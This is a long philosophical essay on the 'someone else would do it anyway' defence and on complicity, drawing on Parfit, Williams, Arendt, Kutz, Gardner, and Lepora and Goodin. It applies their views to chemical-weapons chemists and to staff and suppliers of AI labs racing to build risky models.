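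Parfit had changed his mind well before Jackson's essay came out. He had called it a mistake to ignore what we together do, but in the 1988 draft, which acknowledges a debt to Jackson's earlier *Group morality* (1987), he says "the mistake was mine". He now separates what people ought to do given all the facts, which is objectively right, from what they ought to do given their evidence, which is subjectively right. For example, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and they are equally likely to be in each. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Given the evidence, a rescuer should close the third gate, because it is certain to save nine while each of the others would save five on average. This is right even though the rescuer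 knows that one of the other gates would save all ten.

On this account, X and Y together act objectively wrongly in Case One, but neither does individually. Parfit compares this to people who are weak individually but strong together. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and each deserves as much blame as a successful murderer. If they had agreed to shoot, each had already acted wrongly by making the other more likely to shoot. Parfit held that only individuals can deserve blame. *Non-distributive blameworthiness* (2009) disputes this, arguing that several people's actions can be impermissible and blameworthy together when none is on its own.

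That leaves people who know what the others will do and have agreed on nothing, which is often how rival companies see themselves. Parfit describes two such situations, which look like this for two laboratories:

| Situation | Both build | Only one builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flat valley" | Bad | Bad | Best |
| "Lower peak" | Second best | Bad | Best |

In a flat valley, a laboratory that stops alone does neither good nor harm, but if the other stops too, the result is much better. Parfit concludes that a consequentialist ought to stop if there is the slightest chance that the other laboratory will. On a lower peak, stopping alone makes things worse, so each laboratory has to predict what the other will do.

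The no-difference version describes a flat valley, in which abstaining alone would change nothing. Someone who believes this therefore has a consequentialist reason to abstain, unless the others are certain to carry on or abstaining would involve some loss. The better-hands and counterweight versions describe a lower peak, since a careful company or state that stops alone leaves the technology to someone worse. Parfit notes that even a small loss can turn a valley into a peak, and the chemist's lost salary would be enough.

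When there is no chance that the other will stop, Parfit says little except that we should ask about motives. Soldiers in a firing squad may be obeying orders, or they may want to shield one another from responsibility for the death. *Overdetermination and Obligation* gives motives more weight, concluding that the intention behind an act determines whether it is wrong or permissible in such cases. It rejects Parfit's earlier view that wrongness depends directly on what the group's acts bring about.

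### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky thinks that an act can contribute to an outcome that does not depend on it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she considers a Clinton supporter who sees her vote as real progress towards a victory but doesn't think it will decide the election. When someone points out that it won't, the voter is likely to say instead that she is voting out of duty or to express support. Nefsky thinks the voter's original view got something important right. She rejects the assumption, described in James Fanciullo's *What is the point of helping?*, that an act that makes no difference to an outcome can only be superfluous to it. If Nefsky is right, the possible effects of an act can be a reason for or against it even when the outcome would be the same either way.

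Her view fits laboratories that are racing each other. As long as it is undecided whether enough of them will continue for a disaster to result, each one that continues helps to bring it about. The replaceable chemist is a harder case. If the laboratory is certain to fill the post, a lack of chemists could not have stopped the weapon, so his acceptance seems superfluous. But unlike the voter, he does the whole job. Although we could call that helping, it is simpler to say that he caused the result, which again raises the question of why causing it should matter.

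Nefsky's critics doubt that helping gives anyone a reason to act. Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account has problematic results in some cases, which suggests that we may never have a reason to help, and that any reason we do have cannot be the one Nefsky identifies. Asker (2023) argues in *The problem of collective impact* that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards for a general solution.

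### What if everyone reasoned so?

If every qualified chemist accepted the argument, the laboratory would never lack staff, and the chemists would together make weapons that each of them wished did not exist. The universalising question, "What if everyone reasoned like that?", shows that the chemists as a group could have prevented this result. It also shows that the factual premise may be true of each chemist partly because the others believe the same argument.

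Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not show that one chemist's refusal would do any good. Glover, drawing on David Lyons, argues that a utilitarian who applies this test has to describe the act fully, including everything that affects its results. The utilitarian should therefore ask what would happen if every biologist with the right skills took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise have taken it, rather than what would happen if all scientists worked on chemical weapons. The more complete the description, the closer the answer comes to the answer for a single chemist. Gertrude Ezorsky and J. H. Sobel tried to avoid this result by limiting what the description may include about other people's behaviour. Glover replies that people who follow the test may then choose acts with much worse results, because the omitted behaviour affects what happens.

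Lyons also thought it unfair to leave the work to others. His example is a car that six men can push uphill when eight offer to help. Glover accepts that a man who doesn't push makes it harder for the rest, but points out that someone who stays at home on election day doesn't make voting more tiring for anyone else. The complaint has some force against a chemist who takes a well-paid post that colleagues have turned down at a cost to themselves, but the unfairness is to the colleagues, not to the weapon's victims.

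Parfit's 1984 chapter has a more practical answer. People who each did the best they could, given what the others did, may still not have done what they ought. They should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could do better and, if they could, persuaded the group to do it. This advice still holds after Parfit's change of mind, because persuading people is an individual act that has its own effects. A company that says its rivals would build the technology anyway therefore has to explain what it did to persuade them not to. Amodei's call for companies to agree on limits is at least an attempt at this, as was Bethe's appeal to the scientists of all countries.

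Glover has a different worry about everyone reasoning this way. He thinks a defence that is sound in a few cases would do damage if it became popular, because most people do not calculate consequences subtly and lean towards their own interests. In his view, a consequentialist can consistently accept the argument and keep quiet about it. He concludes that when the argument succeeds, it may sometimes be better not to say so in print.

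### The replaceable executioner

The best defence of the moral premise starts from another of Parfit's cases. A hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that works a lift. Five people are available, but one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten people whom nobody else will reach. Clearly he should go, since the other four will save the miners, and the ten will die if he stays to take part in the larger rescue. But it seems inconsistent for him to disregard good that would happen without him and still give weight to harm that would happen without him.

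A consequentialist can also explain much of the horror people feel at hired killers and torturers. Real killers are rarely certain that someone would replace them, and when enough is at stake, even a tiny chance of making a difference matters. As Parfit says, a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Killers also tend to have motives that we are right to fear. Without the uncertainty, the bad motives and the side effects, abstaining would involve some loss and help nobody. The defender of the premise can then ask for whose sake the person ought to abstain.

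Suppose a state is about to hang an innocent prisoner. Ten equally skilled hangmen are on call, and the first accepts the job because the fee will pay for his child's medicine. If there were only one substitute, with an even chance of refusing, the first hangman's refusal would have a 50 per cent chance of saving the prisoner. With nine substitutes, each with an independent even chance of refusing, the chance falls to about one in 500. If all nine are certain to accept, his refusal cannot save the prisoner. On the moral premise, the prisoner's death then does not make it wrong for him to accept. A strict consequentialist must go further and say that he ought to accept, because refusing would leave his child worse off and the prisoner no better off.

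This means that the more willing hangmen a state has, the less wrong it is for each of them to hang an innocent man. If a regime had corrupted the whole profession, hardly any of its hangmen would be doing wrong. Glover would accept this conclusion about the hangman if there really were no side effects to count against taking part, but many people will think it a good reason to reject the premise. Parfit's later view softens the conclusion only a little. He can blame a hangman who wants the prisoner dead, or who never asked whether anyone else would do the job. But a hangman who knows the other nine would do it, and wishes the prisoner could live, does not intend to shorten the man's life in Parfit's sense.

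Defenders can reply that the premise, read literally, means only that the outcome does not make the hanging wrong. The hanging may still be wrong because the prisoner has a right not to be killed by this hangman, which the other nine cannot waive by being willing to kill him themselves, or because the hangman is complicit in the state's crime. But read this way, the premise does little to help the chemist decide whether he may take the job.

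## Integrity: why it may matter who does it

If a hangman's refusal would not save the prisoner, any argument against taking the job must rest on something other than the prisoner's death. Bernard Williams looked for such an argument in the connection between people and their own acts. In his half of Smart and Williams, he gave two examples that philosophers still argue about.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health rules out many jobs, and his wife supports the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that refusing won't make the job or the laboratory go away. He says the post will certainly go to a rival who has no such scruples and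 would probably push the research along faster. He admits that he is helping George partly because this rival alarms him.

Jim is on a botanical expedition when he walks into the square of a small South American town. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty of the inhabitants, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim does it, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the prisoners are begging him to accept.

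A utilitarian would say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and would find both answers obvious. Williams thinks the answer about George is wrong and the answer about Jim is probably right, but not obviously so.

Unlike the nerve-agent chemist, George has a replacement who is likely to do more harm than he would. Williams therefore grants the main claim of the better-hands version and still thinks George need not accept the job. George needs a stronger reason to refuse than the chemist does, because his must outweigh some harm to other people as well as the lost salary.

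It is unclear how much harm George would prevent by taking the job. Williams says only that the rival is likely to show more zeal, not how much sooner the weapons would be developed or whether anyone would use them. Jim, by contrast, can save nineteen people who are standing in front of him. Some of the difference between the two verdicts may come from the stakes and have little to do with integrity.

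### Projects and commitments

Williams is attacking what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Consequentialists accept this idea because they care about what happens. Williams agrees that the victims' relatives could truly tell Jim that he could have prevented the deaths, but he denies that Jim would have made Pedro shoot. If the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. The captain and Pedro have their own plans, and Jim's refusal only leaves them free to carry out those plans.

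Williams calls the things people pursue their projects. These range from getting enough to eat to supporting a cause, and one of his examples of a cause is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. Utilitarians have the project of bringing about the best outcome, but that project would be empty if nobody wanted anything else. Some projects are commitments, which people take so seriously that they see them as what their lives are about.

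A utilitarian can count the satisfaction George gets from keeping to his commitment, but will find it outweighed. Williams thinks it absurd to expect George to step aside from something he has built his life around "just because someone else's projects have so structured the causal scene". Other people's plans would then determine what George does. Williams calls this demand an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because it separates him from the convictions behind his actions.

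Williams argues that George's revulsion expresses his belief that the work is wrong. If George treats it as an unpleasant sensation to weigh against others, he has already given up that belief. Williams's argument is not that George would be miserable in the job. A utilitarian could add that misery to the sum, or call it irrational because George would have done the right thing by utilitarian standards.

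If George is committed to abolishing chemical weapons, he might serve that commitment better by taking the job and slowing the research. Williams's argument therefore works only if George also cares about not making the weapons himself. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams’s integrity objection as a psychological problem*, notes that the objection has turned many philosophers against utilitarianism but is hard to state precisely, as its many competing interpretations show.

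### Agent-relative reasons

One way to state the integrity argument is in terms of agent-relative reasons, which are reasons for a particular person to do or avoid something, rather than reasons for anyone to make more or less of it happen. Parents have an agent-relative reason to feed their own children, which is different from the reason everyone has to want children fed.

Suppose a chemist could keep five colleagues out of weapons work by doing a month of it himself. If his only reason is that there should be less weapons work, he should do it. But if he has an agent-relative reason, which is a reason not to make weapons himself, he has some reason to decline, even though more weapons work will then get done.

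George can accept the moral premise and still have this reason to refuse, because it concerns what he would be doing in the laboratory.

Agent-relative reasons can look irrational. If making nerve agents is so bad, it seems strange for George to mind his own share of the work more than the total. Many people would appeal to the difference between acting and letting things happen. Williams thinks that difference matters but is too unclear to settle hard cases, and he relies instead on the difference between a person's own projects and someone else's. He also asks how far an objection to killing people is just an objection to their being killed. To the extent that Jim objects to people being killed, whoever kills them, he should shoot, since that leaves nineteen more people alive.

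Williams also wonders whether it matters that Jim's villagers are real and present, while the victims in other cases may be hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. If it does, George's refusal is easier to defend, since nobody knows who his rival's weapons would kill. But this defence is uncomfortable, because those people would die just as the villagers would.

A reason that comes from George's commitments also doesn't apply to everyone. George's rival is not opposed to chemical warfare. If the research is central to the rival's life, then on Williams's account he shows integrity by taking the post. So integrity can explain why George should refuse, but to show that everyone should, we would need a reason that also applies to people who don't share his convictions.

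### The charge of clean hands

Glover objected that the person who says "not through me" keeps his hands clean at other people's expense. Williams answered in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay in his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*. He took up Glover's phrase for the fault, "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue".

Williams first rejects some easy replies to these cases. Utilitarians who dislike the conclusion tend to invoke side effects that they would never find convincing in another context. Some of their opponents reply that people who make threats can't be trusted to keep their word, which Williams calls a "cop-out" when they offer it as a general answer. If the captain breaks his promise to Jim, twenty people die, just as they would if Jim refused. Judged by outcomes alone, Jim should therefore shoot if there is any chance that the captain is honest. George, however,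 could make things worse by taking the job, since the research could speed up if the laboratory hired his rival as well.

Williams then argues that self-indulgence is a matter of motive. A man may do something reckless because he loves Isolde, or because he likes to think of himself as Tristan, her great lover in medieval legend. Only the second motive is self-indulgent. Similarly, a utilitarian who abandons a dependent for the sake of the general welfare may care more about being a good utilitarian than about anyone's welfare.

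On this account, people show integrity when they act on what they care about most deeply. Integrity is not itself a motive, and their thoughts are about the things they care about. When George refuses, he may be thinking about nerve gas and what it does to people, not about himself. We learn from the words "not through me" that he refuses, but not why. He could be acting out of pride or fear of contamination, but he could also hate these weapons.

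Williams adds that nobody can have such feelings wholeheartedly and also set them aside whenever a utilitarian calculation goes against them. A utilitarian who is glad that people like George exist must therefore accept that it is good for some people to give what utilitarians consider the wrong answer.

This is a good reply to the accusation about George's motives, but a less convincing one to the complaint that other people suffer for his refusal. If the rival's zeal means that a weapon is ready a year earlier and kills people in that year, it doesn't help them that George was thinking about nerve gas when he refused. To answer that complaint, Williams has to fall back on his earlier claim that George is not responsible for his rival's work in the way he is for his own.

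### Ashford: integrity and the state of the world

In *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, Ashford (2000) argues against Williams that the kind of integrity worth having commits us, as the world now is, to extremely demanding obligations. She thinks this holds on any plausible account of what we owe others, including Williams's own.

For George, this means that integrity can't just be loyalty to his picture of himself. Suppose he thinks of himself as someone who does what he can against chemical weapons. If he turns down the job and never wonders what his rival is doing, that picture is false. He might make it true by campaigning for a treaty, by warning the public about the laboratory, or even by taking the job, if he really could slow the work. But then he would have to keep checking that he was slowing it, because if he ended up doing the work well instead, his picture of himself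 would also be false.

Ashford's argument does not settle whether George should accept. It does take away the idea that integrity lets him ignore the consequences.

### Arendt and those who stayed in office

The political theorist Hannah Arendt reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she largely accepts the claim made by defendants at the post-war trials that "somebody else could and would have" done what they did, because every bureaucracy treats its officials as replaceable cogs. But she points out that a court tries a person and not a system. If the defendant says he was only a cog, the court asks why he became one, or why he went on being one.

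Many former officials also used the better-hands version. They said they had stayed in their posts to prevent worse, and that those who withdrew had thought only of their own souls. Arendt replies that this might have made political sense if somebody had tried to overthrow Hitler very early on. But the people who said it were usually civil servants whose expert knowledge the regime needed to survive, and they had never conspired against it.

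Arendt's other objection is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The Nazis persecuted the Jews in small steps, and at each step people cooperated because refusing would supposedly make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. Williams gives George a single choice, but Arendt's objection also applies to the choices that could follow. If the laboratory later asks George to do something slightly worse, he can give the same reason for agreeing.

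Arendt says that the people who refused to take part asked whether they could still live with themselves afterwards. They were "unwilling to live together with a murderer—themselves", and did not expect their refusal to change the world. Their thought depends on a concern for other people, even though it sounds like the concern with oneself that Williams says integrity doesn't need. A person who did not already care about the victims would have no trouble living with having murdered them. Arendt also accepts powerlessness as an excuse for withdrawing from public life. Someone who makes the better-hands argument can't use that excuse, because they claim to have some power.

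In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, Luban (2021) tests Arendt's view against the cases of two lawyers who stayed in their posts under the Nazis. Bernhard Lösener, a convinced Nazi, was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. He helped draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 and fought for clauses that reduced the number of people they covered. Helmuth James von Moltke, who hated the regime, worked in military intelligence and tried to make the army obey international law. Luban concludes that both saved lives and that neither lost his moral judgement. He finds Arendt's advice to go home too easy. The regime would have collapsed if everyone had followed it, but very few people follow such advice.

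Luban is less convinced by Lösener's defense of his conduct than Lösener was. Lösener claimed that a Party zealot would have replaced him, but his superior was partly on his side and might not have chosen one. Lösener used official records to estimate how many people he had saved, but a protected status on paper did not guarantee anyone's safety. He also held the post for ten years and never explained what he did there when he wasn't fighting over legal definitions.

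According to Luban, staying is justified only for officials who keep trying to prevent some definite harm and have enough freedom to act to succeed, which usually takes allies. He warns of the "effectiveness trap", a term used by James Thomson, who resigned from the US government over the Vietnam War. Officials in this trap keep quiet about one decision so that they will have influence over a later one, and may never speak up.

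These two remarkable men show that staying does not always corrupt people, but two cases can't show how often it does. Much of the evidence about Lösener also comes from his own memoir and testimony. Even if Arendt is wrong about Moltke, she may be right about most of the people who gave the same reasons for staying.

### Hill on protest that changes nothing

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, the philosopher Thomas Hill (1991) considers cases where speaking out would achieve nothing. He describes two common attitudes: some people say that one cannot stand silently by, whatever the results, while others think futile protest is foolish and suspect the protester of a self-righteous wish to be, or to look, morally "pure". Hill defends such protest as a way for people to dissociate themselves from a wrong.

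In *Desert and dissociation*, Bennett (2023) develops a similar idea, comparing dissociation to thanking or mourning. People thank a friend for a favour to do justice to what the friend did, not to get another favour. In the same way, people who distance themselves from a wrongdoer acknowledge how serious the wrong was, and those who don't may become complicit in it. Bennett is writing about how to respond to wrongs already committed, so applying his view to a job offer is a further step.

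Dissociation fills a gap in Williams's account because it does not depend on a commitment that someone has built a life around. A chemist who had never thought about nerve agents before the laboratory called would also have a reason not to be associated with these weapons. *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* (Donohue 2021) gives an everyday example. Agatha tells her roommate Brianna how she plans to cheat in an exam, and Brianna nods along. Donohue thinks Brianna is complicit, even though Agatha would have cheated whatever Brianna said.

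It is less clear whether people can secretly dissociate themselves from something. Rotblat had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving Los Alamos, so his colleagues could not take his departure as a protest.

Thau (2023), in *What's the Point of Protest*, has little patience for this concern with integrity. Thau says that the people who marched against the Iraq War under the slogan "Not in Our Name" should have tried harder to stop it. The war killed more than 300,000 people, and Thau writes that sparing the marchers' integrity means nothing compared with that. This objection is strong against people who settle for a gesture when they could do something more effective. It is weaker against someone who has already tried everything else, because the deaths will then happen with or without the gesture.

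Flanigan (2023) goes further than Hill and argues that victims may harm an aggressor as a form of protest, even when they can't stop the attack. But those victims harm the person who is wronging them. If George's refusal lets a more dangerous chemist take the job, the people harmed as a result have done nothing wrong.

### Does the reason weaken as the stakes rise?

Williams thought that people should act against their principles if the consequences of sticking to them would be bad enough. He suggested that for any type of action we can imagine consequences "so awful that it would be right to do something else". He could not see how anyone could have much faith in a list of exceptions, types of action that are right whatever the consequences, without believing that the list had supernatural backing. Views like his are called threshold views. They hold that people should refuse to do certain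 things even when refusing leads to a worse outcome, unless that outcome would be bad enough.

In a simple model, George's reason not to make nerve agents is as strong as a reason to prevent *k* deaths. If his refusal has a probability *p* of causing *N* extra deaths, he should refuse as long as *pN* is less than *k*. Suppose *k* is 10. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival's zeal will cause 30 extra deaths, the expected number is six, and George should refuse. If there is the same chance of 100 extra deaths, the expected number is 20, and he should take the job.

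Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, Jim must not shoot an innocent person to save 999 people but must shoot to save 1,000, and it is hard to see how one more life could make such a difference. Someone who wanted Jim to save the 999 could apparently also change his duty by putting one more person in danger.

Defenders can reply that the boundary is vague but the difference is still real, as it is between a hill and a mountain. The model suggests a better answer. The reasons for killing grow with the number of lives at stake, and *k* is the point where they match the reason against it. They were almost as strong at 999 lives, so nothing special happens at *k*. Nobody knows how to work out how large *k* is, but we have the same trouble whenever we weigh different kinds of reasons, such as a promise to a friend against a stranger's need.

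Williams had a different worry about thresholds. Once people start asking what would justify a terrible act in an extreme situation, they may stop seeing that situation as exceptional and think it differs from others only in scale. Then it seems irrational not to weigh consequences the same way in ordinary cases. He had some sympathy for people who find certain acts unthinkable and won't discuss when they would commit them. Arendt's officials, who accepted one measure after another, show what can happen to people without that resistance.

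People who build a technology they think could kill everyone are in an extreme situation every working day. With about eight billion people in the world, raising the probability of extinction by one in a million means 8,000 expected deaths. If refusing really did raise total risk by that much, the expected deaths would far exceed a threshold of 1,000. Only an absolutist could still tell George to refuse, and the absolutist would have to say the same even if George's refusal made extinction certain, which is very hard to believe.

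But abstaining may also lower total risk. In the earlier example of a careful firm, joining lowered total risk only if the probability of replacement was above 0.75. Whether or not a firm can have integrity, the person deciding for it might have a reason of integrity to abstain that is as weighty as preventing 1,000 deaths. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that reason would change the decision only if the probability exceeded 0.75 by less than about two millionths. Nobody can forecast a competitor's behaviour that precisely, so integrity would almost never change a decision based on expected deaths.

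Integrity matters more when people don't trust the calculation of consequences. Williams assumes that George and Jim know, beyond reasonable doubt, that refusing will lead to something worse. He adds in a footnote that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result has to be. Someone who can't say whether the chance of being replaced is 60 or 90 per cent doesn't know what George knows, and could reasonably refuse to do something dreadful when its good result is only a guess.

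A strict consequentialist would reply that refusing also rests on a guess, and that we should act on the better guess. This is fair, because requiring stronger evidence for taking part than for refusing already treats one's own acts as special. People who accept Williams's footnote may still build the dangerous thing, but first they need good evidence that a rival would build it and would do more harm.

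## Complicity: sharing in a wrong that would happen anyway

George's reason for refusing weapons work came from his own commitments, so it gave his rival no reason to refuse. Complicity would apply to both men, since people can share in a wrong whatever they care about. The difficulty is explaining how someone can share in a wrong that would have happened without them.

### Kutz and the Dresden bombers

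Christopher Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 men flew in 1,000 aircraft, and the firestorm they started killed about 35,000 civilians in one night without bringing victory any closer. (Historians now usually put the death toll at no more than 25,000.) The same number of people would have died if 999 bombers had flown, so every crewman and every mechanic could truthfully say that he had made no difference.

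If people are accountable only for the difference they make, hardly anyone is accountable for the bombing of Dresden. Kutz drops that assumption and holds people accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) treats this intention as sufficient for some form of accountability, but the form depends on what the person did and their relationship to the victims. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that nobody should accuse an individual airman of homicide, but that he owes the dead responses such as regret and remembrance that a man who spent the war at home in Iowa does not owe.

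The bombers all acted together, whereas the other applicant for the chemist's job is only waiting. Kutz's principle applies to both cases, because the chemist takes part in the weapons programme just as the airman took part in the raid. It also applies to a laboratory's staff when a second laboratory is waiting to build the same system, which Parfit's principle about sets of acts does not cover.

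The connection between rival companies is less clear. An engineer who writes training code takes part in what her own company does, but the companies in a race have no common plan, and each wants the others to lose. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* raises a similar doubt about whether drivers on a fast, deadly motorway are doing something together as a group. Each driver goes at the speed of the traffic, and one who slowed down would make the road slightly more dangerous.

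Rivals may instead be connected by fault. *Being implicated* describes Adam, who knowingly tips a little toxic solvent into a lake. Many other people, told by a normally reliable source that the solvent is harmless, tip in enough to kill the fish many times over. We can be indignant at Adam for his recklessness, but apparently not for the death of the fish. If everyone had known the solvent was toxic, the fish would have died because each person was at fault, and we could hold the outcome against each of them. On this view, a company that calls its rivals reckless is no less responsible for a disaster they cause together, and if anything their recklessness implicates it more.

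### Gardner: accomplices make a difference through others

The legal philosopher John Gardner rejected the idea that people can be complicit without making any difference. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) starts from "not through me", the line of Solzhenitsyn's that Glover had criticised, and argues that a wrong cannot come through people who had no effect on it. Principals, who commit a wrong, and accomplices, who contribute to it, both change the world, but accomplices do so by way of a principal. Someone who hires a hitman causes a death, but the hitman is the killer. The hitman is responsible for the killing, and his employer is responsible for getting him to do it.

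Unneeded help is the hard case for this view. Suppose a woman lends a burglar tools, and he uses them to break into a house that he could have entered without them. Gardner agrees with the English courts that she is complicit only if the tools helped. If they did, she has replaced a burglary she would have had no part in with one she contributed to. The number of burglaries is the same, but Gardner denies that the two cancel out, because she has to answer only for the one she contributed to.

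Gardner says the same about an arms dealer who argues that somebody else would make the sale. The dealer has to justify only his own sales. He may cite the sales he has prevented only if he went into the trade to prevent them. Gardner thinks the defence sounds lame because arms dealers so obviously did not go into the trade for that reason.

Gardner's condition affects the versions of the argument differently. The no-difference version cannot supply the reason for which someone acted, because nobody takes a job in order to leave everything as it was. The better-hands version can, as when Schindler ran his factories partly to keep their workers away from a worse manager. A company that builds AI to keep a careless rival from leading the field might also meet the condition, but an engineer who joined for the salary and decided later that the rival was worse would not. Companies usually have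 both kinds of motive, as Samuel Marks said of commercial pressure and fear of rivals. One way to tell whether the better reason influenced someone is to see whether they stop when it no longer applies, as Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project.

Gardner is more sympathetic to the better-hands version than Williams was. If kidnappers will torture a hundred people unless their captive tortures one, he thinks the captive is probably justified in torturing the one. He leans towards the view that everyone should care about preventing wrongs, whoever would commit them. He adds that people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, so they do best to concentrate on their own.

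The weak point in Gardner's argument is the claim that the dealer makes a difference. Gardner has shown that it matters whose sale it was when someone has to answer for it, but a villager shot with the rifle is no better or worse off because it came from this dealer. The dealer has therefore still made no difference in the sense that the moral premise uses. Gardner's argument doesn't need that claim, because the sale still needs a justification, and the fact that others would have made it doesn't provide one.

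In practice, Kutz and Gardner disagree only about people whose efforts had no effect, such as a bomber crew whose bombs all fell in the river or a researcher whose experiments the company threw away. Kutz would hold them accountable for what the group did. Gardner would say that they tried to contribute and failed, which may be wrong but is not complicity. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward takes a position between them, holding that standard cases of complicity rest on causation but a few rest on other relations between one person's agency and another's.

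### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Kutz and Gardner mostly ask whether someone is complicit, while Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin also ask how complicit they are. According to a review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, their book grew out of a question from a young soldier. After Lepora gave a medical talk in a war-torn country, he asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped. She said yes, and then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

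In a summary of their book *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that has, or could have, a causal effect on it. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. A getaway driver who belongs to the gang is a co-principal, while a taxi driver who realises where his passengers are going and drives on is complicit. Mere association does not amount to complicity. By this definition, Brianna, who nodded along while her roommate planned to cheat, was complicit only if her nod might have encouraged the cheating.

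Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, give a formula in which the "pro tanto blameworthiness" of a complicit act depends on how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing to it, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. "Pro tanto" means "as far as this goes": other considerations may still outweigh the blame. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out the same formula in symbols:

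CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blameworthiness of the complicit act, and the other letters stand for the four factors.

- BF, the badness factor, measures how bad the principal wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame. If one man forces another to commit a murder by threatening his wife, the killer has done something worse, but the man who made the threat is more to blame.
- RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that the act would contribute and knew that the thing it contributed to was wrong. Someone who should have known counts as knowing. If any of the three is missing altogether, RF is zero and so is the blame, as with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint.
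- CF, the contribution factor, covers how central the help was, how close it came to the wrong in the causal chain, whether anyone could reverse it, when it came, and whether the helper made the plan or followed it.
- SP, shared purpose, measures how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. It can be zero in someone who is still to blame.

Whether the wrong would have happened anyway affects how central a contribution was to it. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any nearby possible world, meaning any way things might easily have gone. A contribution is potentially essential if the wrong depends on it in some of those worlds but not all. A backup assassin who never fires is potentially essential, because the first might have missed. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* calls the first assassin essential, but that seems wrong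 if her backup was reliable, since the target would have died without her in many nearby worlds.

The same reasoning applies to the chemist. If the laboratory could easily have hired somebody else, his contribution is only potentially essential, so "someone else would have done it" lowers his blame without removing it. The excuse would clear him completely only if his work could not have made a difference however events unfolded, which is a much stronger claim than that another applicant was waiting.

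### A researcher, a safety researcher and a chip supplier

Suppose a company wrongs the public by training a model that it knows carries a serious risk of catastrophe. Three parties help: a researcher who trains the company's frontier models, a safety researcher at the same company, and the firm that supplies its chips. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works. The badness of the wrong is 10 for all three.

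| Contributor | Responsibility (0–1) | Contribution (0–1) | Shared purpose (0–5) | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training researcher | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 + 2.7 = 6.3 |
| Safety researcher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Chip supplier | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 + 0 = 4.0 |

The training researcher's work is close to the wrong and central to it, but her contribution is well below 1 because the company could replace her. She does not want a catastrophe, but she shares the company's aim of building the model. If she helped plan the training run and made the plan her own, she might be a co-principal, and the formula would no longer apply to her. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* treats a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm as a contributor to whatever harm others later do with it, but treats consultants who install a tracking database for an oppressive regime as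 co-principals.

The safety researcher's score depends on what the company does with her work. If it will not release the model until she has tested it, her contribution might rise to 0.4 and her score to 4.5. The formula also counts the good she does, so it is less unfair to someone trying to prevent harm than it first looks. If her work makes the model safer and lowers the badness from 10 to 6, her own score falls to about 3.1 and the training researcher's to about 4.9. A safety researcher therefore has to ask whether her work makes the model less dangerous or only easier to release.

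The supplier is furthest from the training run and wants only to sell chips, but its score is high because, in this example, few other firms could make them. If a competitor could fill the order, the supplier's contribution might be 0.2 and its score 1.6, but it would still be complicit. *An ethical defense of safer supply* likewise describes how, on Gregory Mellema's account of complicity, a man who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. The same question arises when one state supplies another's weapons programme.

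Different scores could reverse the order of the three, and nobody knows how to measure shared purpose on a scale of 0 to 5. Oddly, the second term also leaves out badness, so wanting a massacre adds no more blame than wanting a shoplifting, unless the score for shared purpose already includes how bad the purpose was. The review of the book calls the framework "a bit clunky" but useful for thinking through a predicament. That seems right, because the formula separates questions that people in these jobs tend to treat as one, such as "could they replace me?" and "do I want what they want?"

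### Complicity that is justified

None of these scores determines whether the three should stop. Lepora and Goodin think complicity is always wrong in itself but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. The review quotes them as saying that contributing to a wrong "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", and reports that Schindler is one of their examples. An aid agency that lets a warlord take some of its food so that it can feed the starving is in the same position. They would describe the agency as choosing a lesser evil rather than as doing nothing wrong because it meant well.

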